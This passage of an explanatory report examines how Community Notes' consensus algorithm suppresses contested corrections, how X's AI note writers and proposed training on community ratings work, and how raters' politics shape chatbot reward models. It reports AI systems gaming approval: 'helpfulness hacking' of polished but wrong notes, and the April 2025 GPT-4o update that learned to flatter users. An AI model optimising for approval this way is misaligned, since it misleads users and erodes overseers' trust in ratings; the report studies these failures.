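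DiResta found 60 proposed notes on 29 of these posts, which together had about 25 million views. Fifty-one of the notes correctly rejected the claim, but X displayed none of them. An outside tool that separates notes with too few ratings from notes whose raters disagree classed nearly all of these notes as lacking consensus, so a shortage of ratings was not the cause.

DiResta suspects that people who believed the election was stolen blocked the correction. Alternatively, the posts may have reached too few raters from one side, because people mostly rate notes on posts that appear in their feeds. More varied raters would help in the second case, but might only confirm the disagreement in the first.

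A simplified calculation shows how the algorithm can reject a true note and accept a false one. As in the earlier example, there are two camps of raters. A note's intercept is the average of their two approval rates minus the general tendency to call notes helpful, which Truong and colleagues put at 0.17 on X. A note needs an intercept of at least 0.40 to appear. The approval rates below are invented.

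| Note | First camp | Second camp | Intercept | Appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate correction of a rumour the second camp believes | 90% | 10% | 0.33 | No |
| Accurate but trivial background | 70% | 70% | 0.53 | Yes |
| Mistake that both camps believe | 80% | 80% | 0.63 | Yes |

The corrective note would narrowly pass even if only 24% of the second camp found it helpful. But when the claim has become a test of loyalty, even that many may not. The algorithm has no information about the election results, so it can't distinguish good objections from a refusal to accept the evidence.

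It is less clear how often false notes pass. Columbia Journalism Review quotes a NewsGuard editor who has seen inaccurate notes. It also describes a proposed note that wrongly dated an MSNBC video of a protest to 2017. X never approved the note, but people spread screenshots of it, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the error. The Los Angeles notes also included mistakes, among them an early draft by X's own AI tool. In both cases, the requirement for agreement kept the false notes off the posts.

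Laprevotte also cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of the notes on COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. Vaccines are a divisive subject, so this is good evidence that notes that pass are usually right, at least where there is solid research to cite. The more common failure seems to be that accurate notes don't appear. Laprevotte's randomly chosen raters can't show whether notes are accurate, because they judged helpfulness, and they too could find a popular mistake helpful.

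### What is missing from a training set of agreed notes

If a developer uses the notes that reached agreement as examples of good corrections, most of them would probably be accurate, but they would not reflect the range of claims that people tried to correct. Suppose contributors propose 1,000 notes about scams and 1,000 about election claims, and 20% of the scam notes and 2% of the election notes reach agreement. The training set would contain 200 notes about scams and 20 about elections, so election claims would make up half of the proposals but 9% of the examples. Reweighting could correct this imbalance, but not for claims like the Los Angeles rumour, which had no displayed notes.

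The few contested notes that pass may also be unusual, since they are likely to address easier claims or use wording that neither side minds. A model trained on them could learn to write mild background, like some notes on Meta's platforms, when the post needed a plain correction.

Training a model to treat the remaining notes as bad would make this worse. Most of them have no verdict, and the model would learn from the 51 accurate notes about the Los Angeles vote that correcting such a rumour is a mistake. This is the selective-labels problem again, except the label here depends on whether two camps agreed.

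The supply of contested notes may also shrink. Truong and colleagues cite research showing that people whose notes never appear are less likely to keep contributing. The share of authors still active six months after their first note fell from 63% in early 2023 to 44% in late 2024. If notes on divisive claims are the least likely to appear, the people who write them will probably be among the first to leave.

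## Training note-writing models on community ratings

By September 2026, AI systems were writing more than half of the notes that X displays, and X had trained one of the models that write them on what contributors had found helpful. Raters' political disagreements can therefore influence both which notes readers see and what a language model learns to write.

### The proposal

Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* that language models write notes alongside people, while only people rate them. The ratings would also train the models through *reinforcement learning from community feedback* (RLCF), a variant of the RLHF used for chatbots. Three members of X's Community Notes team took part in the work.

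The reward model for RLCF would predict how several different kinds of rater would judge a note, rather than which of two answers people prefer. The language model drafts a note, the reward model predicts the ratings from each kind of rater, and the bridging formula turns these predictions into an expected note intercept. The training algorithm then makes the language model more likely to write drafts with a high expected intercept. Contributors rate the notes that the model submits, and their ratings are used in the next round of training.

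The invented ratings below show how this changes what the model learns. The crowd's average assumes three left-leaning raters for every right-leaning one, while the last column weights both groups equally, roughly as a note's intercept does.

| Draft | Left-leaning raters | Right-leaning raters | Average of the crowd | Average of the two camps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt correction | 90% | 40% | 77.5% | 65% |
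| Careful correction | 72% | 68% | 71% | 70% |
| Background that avoids the claim | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

A reward based on the crowd's average rating would teach the model to write the blunt correction, which the larger camp prefers. Weighting the camps equally would rank the careful correction above the blunt one, but the background information would earn the highest reward because it gives nobody a reason to object.

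Li and colleagues warn that a model trained only to maximise the predicted score would settle on a safe, bland style. They suggest also rewarding notes with a new style, framing or line of research, but leave open how to measure novelty and how much it should count.

### The system X has built

X admitted the first AI writer to Community Notes in September 2025, through an interface open to outside developers. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules for these writers and X's own system, the Community Writer, as of June 2026.

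A new writer must pass three checks on its 50 latest notes before raters see any of its work. At least 95% of the notes must have working links, and a classifier must find at least 98% of the notes free of harassment and abuse. The third check uses ClaimOpinion, a small language model trained on past ratings, which predicts whether a note addresses the post's claims without adding opinion. At least 30% of the notes must score higher than the bottom 20% of notes X has displayed, and no more than 30% may score as low as the bottom 5%. Of 65 accounts that began this process, 32 submitted notes to raters. Of the rest, only five failed the ClaimOpinion check, and the others stopped before their fiftieth note or passed but never published.

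After admission, a writer's daily limit depends on its success:

Hit rate = (notes rated helpful – notes rated unhelpful) / all notes

Writers with a hit rate of 10% can write 50 notes a day, and those with 20% can write the maximum of 500. The main version of the calculation ignores notes that have no verdict and fewer than ten ratings, so choosing posts that few people see doesn't lower a writer's hit rate, but writing notes on which raters disagree does.

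This gives developers a strong reason to avoid contested topics. In the earlier example, 20% of notes about scams and 2% of notes about election claims succeeded. A writer who submitted equal numbers of both, with none rejected outright, would have a hit rate of 11%, which allows 80 notes a day. Without the election notes, the hit rate would be 20% and the limit 500.

#### From a post to a displayed note

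AI writers can only write notes on posts that users have questioned, by requesting a note or through other signals such as asking Grok whether a post is true. X sorts these posts into four feeds. A post starts in the largest feed and moves to smaller ones as more users question it, so the same post can appear in several rows below. The figures cover the Community Writer's work from 2 to 29 June 2026.

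| Feed | Posts in feed | Posts selected | Posts with a draft | Posts with a submitted note | Posts with a displayed note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 11,995 | 11,995 | 6,938 | 1,969 | 206 |
| Large | 64,627 | 55,840 | 41,922 | 12,496 | 988 |
| XL | 181,702 | 98,858 | 69,857 | 14,124 | 1,361 |
| XXL | 682,889 | 116,649 | 76,787 | 8,981 | 946 |

In all but the smallest feed, a classifier called the Notable Post Model first selects posts. It uses a post's text, author and engagement to predict whether any note on the post would succeed. Two language models, Grok 4.20 and CN Grok (a version with extra training on Community Notes data), then research the selected posts and write up to three drafts each. ClaimOpinion picks the best draft from each model. Other models reject drafts that seem unlikely to succeed, repeat recent mistakes or cite sources that don't match the post's images.

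After a note is submitted, another model checks the incoming ratings every minute. It separately counts ratings from the two ends and the middle of the viewpoint scale, and deletes notes that it predicts will fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

The system produced about 240,000 drafts in June, counting second attempts and revisions. It submitted about 40,000, of which about 3,600 were displayed. Models therefore discarded five in six drafts before any human rater saw them.

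The Community Writer supplied 41% of proposed notes on X that month and 52% of displayed ones, while using only 22% of contributors' ratings. Part of this efficiency comes from deleting weak notes early. Miller and colleagues think AI notes add to human work, since 42% of the posts with a displayed note had no proposed note from a person. But some people may not have written a note because an AI note was already there. The number of displayed notes per day had grown by 86% since the launch, so AI writers very probably increased the total.

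The Notable Post Model learns from whether a post received a displayed note, which is a weak training label because a false post on which raters couldn't agree counts as one that doesn't need a note. Of the posts on which people had written a successful note, 73.4% appeared in the largest feed, and 55.8% remained after the model's selection. These figures don't measure how many misleading posts the model skipped among those on which nobody had written a successful note.

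#### How much of this is RLCF

X has adopted the proposal's division of labour, in which writers compete openly and only humans rate the notes. In February 2026 it also introduced Collaborative Notes, in which Grok drafts a note and revises it in response to contributors' ratings and written suggestions, according to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026). This resembles another of Li and colleagues' ideas, that raters' comments could guide immediate revisions.

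CN Grok comes closest to RLCF. Miller and colleagues say that its training uses information about what people previously found helpful, but they don't say what the reward was or whether the reward predicted each camp's ratings separately, and they don't mention a reward for novelty. The model that screens CN Grok's drafts predicts only whether a note will succeed overall.

They also don't report how much the extra training helped. X should have the data to measure this, because it allowed the system to submit a Grok 4.20 note alongside CN Grok's on a random 10% of posts. Comparing these pairs would nearly isolate the effect of training, although the two models also receive different instructions.

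### AI and human notes on the same posts

The most careful comparison so far, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), tested a note-writing system that was not trained on ratings. Li and Bakker, who had both worked on the RLCF proposal, built it from commercial models. Grok-4-fast gathered evidence, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini decided whether to write a note and drafted it. Between November 2025 and January 2026, the system published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People had written 1,332 notes on the same posts, and 42,521 contributors rated the AI notes, the human notes or both.

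| Raters | AI notes rated helpful | Human notes rated helpful | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% | 11.5 |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% | 12.8 |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% | 5.7 |

All three groups preferred the AI notes on average, but left- and right-leaning raters differed by 6.4 points on the AI notes and by less than one point on the human notes.

Right-leaning raters' preference for AI notes nearly disappears after adjustment for differences between individual notes and raters. On a scale from 0 ("not helpful") to 1 ("helpful"), the published coefficients imply an AI advantage of about 0.10 among neutral and left-leaning raters, but only 0.01 among right-leaning ones. The AI notes cited Reuters, the BBC and Snopes much more often than human notes did, which may have put off some conservatives, though Li and Bakker didn't test this. RLCF could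 help, because predicting each camp's ratings separately would reward the model for writing notes that the more sceptical side finds helpful.

The AI notes did best on posts about health and medicine and about conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, where authoritative sources are easy to find. They had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, which the system had no specialised tools to detect. Li and Bakker treat these differences as exploratory.

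The AI notes got higher ratings, but X displayed a smaller share of them (13.1%, against 18.0% of the human notes). Raters also rejected a smaller share of the AI notes outright (1.1% against 4.1%). On posts with both AI and human notes, two thirds of the human notes appeared before the AI notes. Human notes also collected nearly twice as many ratings on average, and the bridging algorithm gives lower scores to notes with few ratings.

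To remove this disadvantage, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then scored slightly higher (0.21 against 0.18), but the difference in how many would have been displayed was not statistically significant. In direct comparisons, 71% of people's ratings were the same for both notes. When the ratings differed, the AI note was rated higher 54.4% of the time. The AI notes were therefore roughly as good as the human notes on the same posts, and perhaps a little better.

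#### A larger advantage in seven months of data

*AI Writers on Community Notes*, an evaluation by the R Street Institute, a US think tank, found that X displayed 18.0% of the notes by 24 AI accounts and 8.9% of human notes between September 2025 and March 2026. Among political notes, X displayed 15.8% of those by AI accounts and 5.7% of those by humans. AI notes needed 304 ratings for each note displayed, compared with 908 for human notes.

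Much of this gap probably comes from differences in the posts that AI writers and people write about. AI writers receive posts that several users have already questioned, while people can write notes on anything. In Li and Bakker's sample, where AI writers and people wrote about the same posts, human notes succeeded 18.0% of the time, about twice as often as in R Street's data.

R Street also reports that raters judged 88.8% of AI notes and 68.5% of human notes helpful, counting only notes with a final verdict. This leaves out notes that raters disagreed about. A writer could produce many one-sided notes and still score very well on this measure, as long as X classified them as unresolved rather than unhelpful.

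When raters explained why a note was unhelpful, they were less likely to call AI notes biased or speculative than human ones, but more likely to call them unnecessary (50.6% against 42.4%). One AI note correctly explained where a meme character came from but missed that the post was a joke.

### X's own share of the notes

R Street could not identify who ran the AI accounts. It described the most productive writers as small operators, often individuals, and cited them in arguing against state laws that would burden small AI developers. In May 2026, Indicator likewise wrote that power over the programme was passing to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers".

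The work by Miller and colleagues, along with the code X released, revealed that X ran the dominant accounts. DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, reports that six accounts powered by the Community Writer wrote more than 90% of all AI notes in September. The share of displayed notes written by AI had risen quickly:

| Period | Writers counted | Share of displayed notes |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 to March 2026 | All 24 active AI accounts (R Street) | 13.9% |
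| First three weeks of May 2026 | Eight AI accounts (Indicator) | 50.3% |
| 2 to 29 June 2026 | Community Writer (Miller and colleagues) | 52% |
| September 2026 | Six Community Writer accounts (DiResta) | 55% |

The last three figures leave out some AI writers, so the total for AI was probably a little higher.

Notes by X's AI writer aren't clearly better than its competitors'. About 9% of them succeed when deleted notes are included, a rate DiResta finds similar to those of other leading AI writers and lower than those of some prolific human writers. But among notes that had gathered enough ratings, Miller and colleagues found that X's writer had a small advantage over other AI writers.

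X's system follows the same admission rules and limits as everyone else's, but X can use Grok and search its own posts for free, and it can afford to discard tens of thousands of drafts. X's rules also forbid developers to train foundation models on its content, which may prevent competitors from building an equivalent of CN Grok. X's system usually submits the first AI note on a post. Early notes have longer to collect ratings, which improves their chances of success and helps the writer keep a high limit.

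*I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes the difficulties of running an AI note writer. The bot watches for note requests about US elections and drafts corrections, which DiResta approves before submission. Many state and local election websites block automated visitors. Officials also explain incidents on X, where the bot would need paid access to find their posts. So it often has to wait until a journalist or fact-checker publishes the same information elsewhere.

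One aim of Community Notes was to stop the company from deciding what counts as misinformation. DiResta argues that X has taken back much of that power, although raters must still approve each note. Miller and colleagues reply that users guide the system through their requests and ratings, and that people remain the final authority. Both descriptions are accurate. Raters decide which notes appear, but X's models increasingly determine which notes they are given to rate.

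### Writing for approval

A model trained to earn helpful ratings may learn to please raters instead of informing readers, much as chatbots can learn to flatter their users. Li and colleagues warn of "helpfulness hacking", in which a model writes polished, neutral-sounding notes that are wrong. Better models could also assemble convincing evidence for almost any claim, making errors harder for raters to notice.

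The designers' main safeguard is that human raters must still approve a note before it appears on the site. Columbia Journalism Review found cases where this worked. One AI writer described a September 2025 incident as happening "after Trump's presidency ended in January 2021", apparently because it didn't account for his second term, and raters kept the note off the site. But that mistake was easy to catch. Li and Bakker, R Street, and Miller and colleagues all measured success by raters' approval, and none had fact-checkers verify the AI notes, so their results can't show whether approval is becoming a worse measure of accuracy.

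Li and colleagues also propose giving raters AI assistance. One model would criticize a note's sources and reasoning, another would defend them, and the rater would judge between the two. This could expose errors that a hurried reader would miss, although the models could also make mistakes.

It is less clear whether notes are becoming more uniform. A single system now writes over half of the displayed notes and chooses its drafts with models trained on past approval, so patterns in its writing will recur across many notes even if each note is good. Li and colleagues expect human writers to provide variety and cover what the models overlook. R Street found that people kept writing about 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month through March 2026, so AI had not driven them away by then, but R Street's data end before X's system came to dominate.

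The large number of notes could also exhaust the raters. In R Street's data, about one in six ratings of AI notes included the complaint that the note wasn't needed, and R Street estimates that volunteers spent 6,900 hours on these ratings. X's filters and early deletions reduce this waste, but they may also remove a note before enough people from both sides have seen it, since a note generally needs at least ten ratings to be displayed. Li and colleagues suggest adapting approved notes to similar posts, which would require fewer ratings but could put notes on posts where readers see no need for them.

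#### Learning from its own results

The Community Writer already learns partly from how its own notes turn out. One of its filters compares each new draft with the system's 100 latest successes and 100 latest failures. The Notable Post Model counts any displayed note as a success, including those the Community Writer wrote.

This could narrow the choice of topics. Suppose a system writes 500 notes about scams and 500 about election claims, with the same success rates as before, 20% and 2%. If it divides the next 1,000 notes in proportion to its successes, it will write 909 about scams and 91 about elections. Of the 1,000 after that, only about ten will be about elections.

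X's system doesn't follow such a crude rule, and two features counteract the loop. User requests keep bringing in new posts, and successful human notes help train the Notable Post Model on subjects the AI has rarely covered. In June, 30% of the posts with a displayed note had no proposed note from an AI writer. But neither feature helps much with topics where human notes also fail.

Miller and colleagues break down their results by topic but not by the posters' politics, so they can't show whether the loop affects one party more. X could test this by submitting a small random sample of the drafts its models reject and comparing the ratings by the poster's party. X would also need to draft notes for some of the posts that the Notable Post Model skipped, since those posts otherwise never get a draft.

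## Viewpoint bias in the feedback that trains chatbots

X displays a note only if raters from opposing camps support it, and RLCF would build that requirement into training. The usual reward model for a chatbot instead learns one score per answer from everyone's ratings, so the camp that supplies more ratings has more influence on the score.

### How one score combines two camps

Most reward models turn scores into predicted choices with the formula given in the first section, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, calls this *Bradley–Terry model* a common framework for modelling preferences. Solved for the gap between two answers' scores, it becomes

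r(A) – r(B) = ln(p / (1 – p))

where *p* is the share of comparisons in which raters pick answer A over answer B.

The formula contains nothing about who did the rating. Suppose two political camps compare the same two answers. The first camp prefers A 90% of the time and the second only 10% of the time. With equal numbers of ratings from each camp, A wins half the comparisons and the reward gap is zero. If the first camp files three ratings in four, the result is different:

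p = 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.70

r(A) – r(B) = ln(0.70 / 0.30) ≈ 0.85

The reward model now scores A higher, though nobody's opinion has changed. This can happen even when the camps are the same size, if members of the first camp rate three times as often.

| Share of ratings from the first camp | Comparisons that A wins | Reward gap in A's favour |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 75% | 70% | 0.85 |
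| 90% | 82% | 1.52 |
| 100% | 90% | 2.20 |

Real camps usually overlap more than this. If 60% of the first camp's ratings and 40% of the second's favoured A, A would win 55% of the time with the same three-to-one imbalance, and the gap would be only 0.20.

The next stage of training can enlarge a small gap. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the formula that reinforcement learning approximates when it adjusts a language model to a reward. For two answers, it amounts to

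Odds of A over B after training = odds before training × e^(β × reward gap)

where β controls how far training may move the model from its starting point. Take a model that was equally likely to give either answer, and a gap of 0.85. With β = 1, it gives answer A 70% of the time, which matches the raters. With β = 5, it gives answer A almost 99% of the time, and the 30% of ratings that went the other way have nearly vanished from its behaviour.

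OpenAI saw a non-political version of this in its early work on summarising Reddit posts. People comparing the summaries tended to prefer longer ones, and the trained models ended up writing summaries of the maximum permitted length. Reward models can also pick up preferences that people don't have. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that superficial features of answers, such as verbosity, correlated positively with reward models' choices (0.36 on average) but slightly negatively with people's (–0.12).

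### Annotators, users and forum voters

Developers can buy annotators' comparisons from specialised companies. Lambert says a typical contract lasts about six weeks, with weekly deliveries and detailed written instructions, and a smaller one costs around $500,000. The developer can decide which answers each annotator sees and how many each one rates. This stops annotators from skipping the answers that suit their side and a few enthusiasts from supplying most of the data, both of which are problems with flags.

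However, assigning the items doesn't remove ingroup bias. Participants in the experiments by Enock and colleagues were also paid and assigned comments to read, yet they flagged more of the abuse aimed at their own side. Annotators who judge whether a chatbot's answer is hateful will probably do the same. The experiments didn't test other kinds of judgment, such as choosing the better of two explanations of tax policy.

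Annotators may also differ politically from the public, because only certain people take the job. The workforce can also be small. OpenAI hired about 80 contractors for its summarisation work and paid them by the hour.

Chatbot users choose when to press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, just as people choose when to report posts. A small, unusually active group probably supplies a large share of these ratings, as on Community Notes. Nobody has tested whether ingroup bias also affects chatbot ratings. A chatbot's answer has no author from the other party to punish, but users may still press thumbs-down when the answer criticises their own party.

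Users also write the questions, and the reward model's score depends on the question as well as the answer. If the two camps phrase their questions differently, the model can learn each camp's preferences separately. In the earlier example, it would favour A by 2.20 when the question sounds like the first camp and B by 2.20 when it sounds like the second. A chatbot trained on these scores would agree with each side, and an audit that used only neutral questions might find no bias. Lambert mentions the open question of whether the same person should write a prompt and rate the answers, since separating the two jobs might reduce flattery.

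Forum votes are a third possible source. A developer can pair two replies to the same post and treat the higher-scoring one as better. OpenAI's summarisation project used posts from Reddit but took all its preferences from the contractors rather than from votes.

Forum votes are more like flags than the other two sources are. Voters choose what to read, other people wrote the replies, and a downvote may express only disagreement. Moderators can skew the data further before anyone collects it. Huang's research found that Reddit moderators were more likely to remove comments that opposed their own politics, so some of the minority's best replies may be missing from the comparisons.

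| Problem found in flags | Paid annotators | Chatbot users | Forum voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative people take part | Likely, through recruitment | Likely | Likely |
| A few people supply most of the data | Developer can prevent it | Likely | Likely |
| Each side judges different items | Developer can prevent it | Likely, since users write the questions | Likely |
| Ingroup bias | Likely when they judge abuse, untested when they compare answers | Untested | Likely for replies that attack a camp, but untested |

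### How clicks helped to change GPT-4o

The best-documented case of user ratings changing a chatbot's behavior is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and made the model flatter its users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the model's behavior.

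An invented example shows why the weights matter. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer one point above a flattering one, while the click signal scores the flattering answer 1.5 points above the frank one. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and the clicks 0.2, the frank answer wins:

0.8 × 1 – 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.5

With equal weights of 0.5, the flattering answer wins by 0.25 points, although neither signal has changed its verdict.

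OpenAI did not publish its weights. It said that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and had probably amplified the shift. The updated model complimented users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Each change in the update, including those to the model's memory of past conversations, had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI suspected that the combination had caused the problem.

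Before the release, OpenAI tried the new model with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Such trials rely partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model that had learned to win thumbs-up ratings would do well in them. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model anyway. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

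Although the problem was flattery rather than partisan bias, the case shows that user ratings can alter a widely used chatbot within one update, and that tests based on similar ratings may miss the change.

### Political lean in reward models and chatbots

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of whether raters' politics affect a model. The researchers asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot answers to questions about gender. They trained separate versions of seven language models on equal numbers of ratings from liberals and conservatives, and used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to score the results.

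The versions trained on liberals' ratings scored about five percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, but toxicity did not differ significantly. Conservatives had found the original answers more emotionally aware than liberals had, so training on their ratings may have changed the models less. The experiment confirms that raters with different politics can produce measurably different models, even when each group supplies the same amount of data. It did not test whether the models favoured a party, and questions about gender may not be typical of political questions in general.

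Liberals in this study also often disagreed among themselves, as did conservatives. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between raters, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no more than chance. For toxicity, it was only 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives. The 90-to-10 split in the earlier example is therefore probably much sharper than most real disagreements about chatbot answers.

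Publicly released reward models show a political lean. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. All three reward models they tested gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The lean was especially strong on climate change, but on taxes the right-leaning statements scored higher.

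A second experiment in the same study makes it less certain that left-leaning raters are the cause. Fulay and colleagues trained twelve reward models only to score true statements above false ones, using collections of scientific and everyday facts with the political content removed. Eleven of the twelve still scored left-leaning statements higher. These models had not learned from human preferences between chatbot answers, so partisan raters of such answers can't explain their lean. Differences in wording between true and false statements did not explain most of it either.

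Elle reached a different result with a different method. She compared the scores of seven reward models with Americans' answers to opinion surveys and found that the models best matched people from the South with less formal education. At least one of these models, from the OpenAssistant project, was also among those that Fulay and colleagues found to lean left.

Both results can be right, because Fulay and colleagues measured which of two opposing statements scored higher, while Elle compared how scores were spread across all possible answers to a question. In Elle's comparison, a reward model that scores the answers almost equally will look most like a group whose members disagree, whatever the group's average opinion. Calling a reward model "left-leaning" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test was used.

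#### From base models to finished chatbots

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) applied the same kind of survey comparison to language models. It included *base models*, which have only learned to predict text from the internet, and models that developers had then trained on human feedback. A score of 1 would mean that a model's answers had the same distribution as a group's. The last column is calculated from the published scores.

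| OpenAI model | Match with conservatives | Match with liberals | Liberal advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci (base model) | 0.773 | 0.774 | 0.001 |
| text-davinci-001 | 0.707 | 0.715 | 0.008 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.748 | 0.767 | 0.019 |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.683 | 0.721 | 0.038 |

The later models in this series were closer to liberals than to conservatives, but text-davinci-003 matched both groups less well than the base model did. It usually put more than 99% of its probability on one answer, whereas liberals disagree among themselves. Strong optimisation of a modest majority preference would have this effect, as the calculation with β = 5 illustrates. However, a smaller feedback-trained model, text-ada-001, remained slightly closer to conservatives.

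The annotators OpenAI described in an earlier paper were mostly young and college-educated, and almost none were over 65. The feedback-trained models matched similar groups best. Santurkar and colleagues nevertheless warn against inferring the annotators' politics from the models, because OpenAI had not disclosed the data or workforce behind its products.

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall in which more than 10,000 Americans judged 24 language models' answers to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, four times that of Google's models, which people on average saw as close to neutral. Models from Elon Musk's xAI had the second-largest,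 so an owner's politics do not reliably predict how users see a model.

An accurate answer can strike people as partisan, so perceived slant doesn't show that an answer is wrong. The study also measured finished products, so its results can't separate the effect of raters from the effects of other training data or the company's instructions to the model.

When the researchers told models to take a neutral stance, participants found the answers less biased, of higher quality and more trustworthy. If annotators react the same way, they may give balanced answers higher ratings, which could partly offset ingroup bias. But the participants had been asked to look for slant, unlike ordinary users who press a thumbs-up button.

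### What the model learned before anyone rated it

A chatbot's political lean can come from any of several training stages. *Pretraining* produces the base model, *supervised fine-tuning* teaches it to imitate example answers, and training on comparisons between answers usually follows. The odds formula shows why the starting point matters. If a base model is twice as likely to give answer A as answer B, and a perfectly balanced crowd produces a reward gap of zero, the trained model will still be twice as likely to give answer A.

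Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, looked for the lean in the data itself. They used language models to classify samples of the text behind three open model families. For one of them, OLMo 3, they could examine all three stages:

| Training data for OLMo 3 | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
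|---|---|---|---|
| Main pretraining data | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Examples for supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| Comparisons between answers | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

The base model already took the same side as the later versions on the policy issues in the study, though less consistently. Across the three model families, the models' stances correlated strongly with those in the training data (0.88 on average). This suggests that the stances originated in pretraining, but a correlation over eight policy issues can't establish that the data caused them.

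The last row of the table is also easy to misread, because preference training depends on the difference between the chosen and rejected answers. Left-leaning text that appears equally in both doesn't push the model in either direction. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) found that the two answers in standard preference datasets often express nearly the same values.

Bhatia and colleagues followed Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through training and classified their answers to questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. Supervised fine-tuning changed the answers quickly. On immigration, one set of real chatbot conversations raised a small Llama model's share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points, while another set of examples raised its share of supportive answers by 15 points.

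Later training on comparisons usually changed the models' stances less, although the effect depended on the algorithm. On climate change, the same comparisons raised the share of supportive answers by one point with one algorithm and by 27 points with another. When the researchers built comparisons in which the chosen and rejected answers took clearly different stances, this training could reshape the model's stances. Partisan raters should therefore have the most influence where the two answers they compare differ politically, and little where the answers are similar.

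Research on attitudes to countries suggests that the later stages of training matter more. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared seven base models with their finished chat versions by asking which of two countries had acted more justifiably in an invented dispute. Six of the seven shifted in the direction associated with their developer's region. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was roughly neutral towards China, while the chat version favoured it by odds of about 18 to 1.

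Six out of seven could still be luck, with a probability of 12.5% by the researchers' own test, and base models may have leanings that forced-choice questions don't reveal. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of human ratings from that of example answers and other developer choices. In the title, the researchers blame "the humans", but their experiment doesn't show whether those humans were annotators or the company's own staff.

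Pretraining can also affect the reward model, because developers usually build it from an existing language model. Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama on identical comparisons. Those built on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and those built on Gemma to words about relationships, such as "love". The gap narrowed with more data and largely closed after about 100,000 comparisons, though reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from the other two at that point. These differences concern general values rather than party positions, but they mean that even a politically balanced set of ratings can produce different rewards depending on the underlying model.

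Some bias arises without any raters. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) tracked a broad measure of bias, not specifically political, through four stages of training. The measure rose from 17.8% after pretraining to 35.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 46.2% after preference training. It reached 51.5% after the fourth stage, which rewards answers a computer can check, such as solutions to math problems, and does not use human preferences in the reward.

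Preference data can still create a lean of its own. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) measured how strongly two OLMo models favoured harmless options. In the ordinary chat model, this preference barely changed during supervised fine-tuning, then jumped during preference training. A related reasoning model went through the same sequence of stages without the jump. The chat model's comparisons had ranked the assistant's replies in conversations, while the reasoning model's had ranked the quality of its reasoning. Since both models had been through preference training, the jump probably came from the content of the chat model's comparisons.

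## Collecting and pooling feedback so that no side dominates

Developers who pay for ratings can limit political imbalance both when they collect the ratings and when they combine them into a reward. Most of the methods come from research on fact-checking and moderation, and only a few have a track record with language models.

### Who rates, and what they see

Random assignment keeps raters from skipping items that embarrass their side or flocking to one answer to raise its score. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, randomly assigned each of 7,434 Americans four of 20 political issues. For each issue, participants stated their own position and rated one randomly chosen chatbot answer, without knowing which model had written it. The main cost is paying people to judge items they wouldn't have chosen. Volunteers may accept assignments too. Resnick,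 Alfayez and colleagues (2021), in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, point to the technology site Slashdot, which assigned its users items to assess.

When most of the raters come from one side, quotas help but random assignment doesn't. For each of 368 news articles, Resnick and colleagues collected 18 ratings from liberals, 18 from conservatives and 18 from everyone else. They recruited on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, where conservatives were harder to find. One part of the study had 184 liberals and 107 conservatives, so the typical conservative had to rate 15 articles and the typical liberal only 10. Ali and colleagues also aimed for political balance when they collected ratings of chatbot answers, but ended up with too few conservatives.

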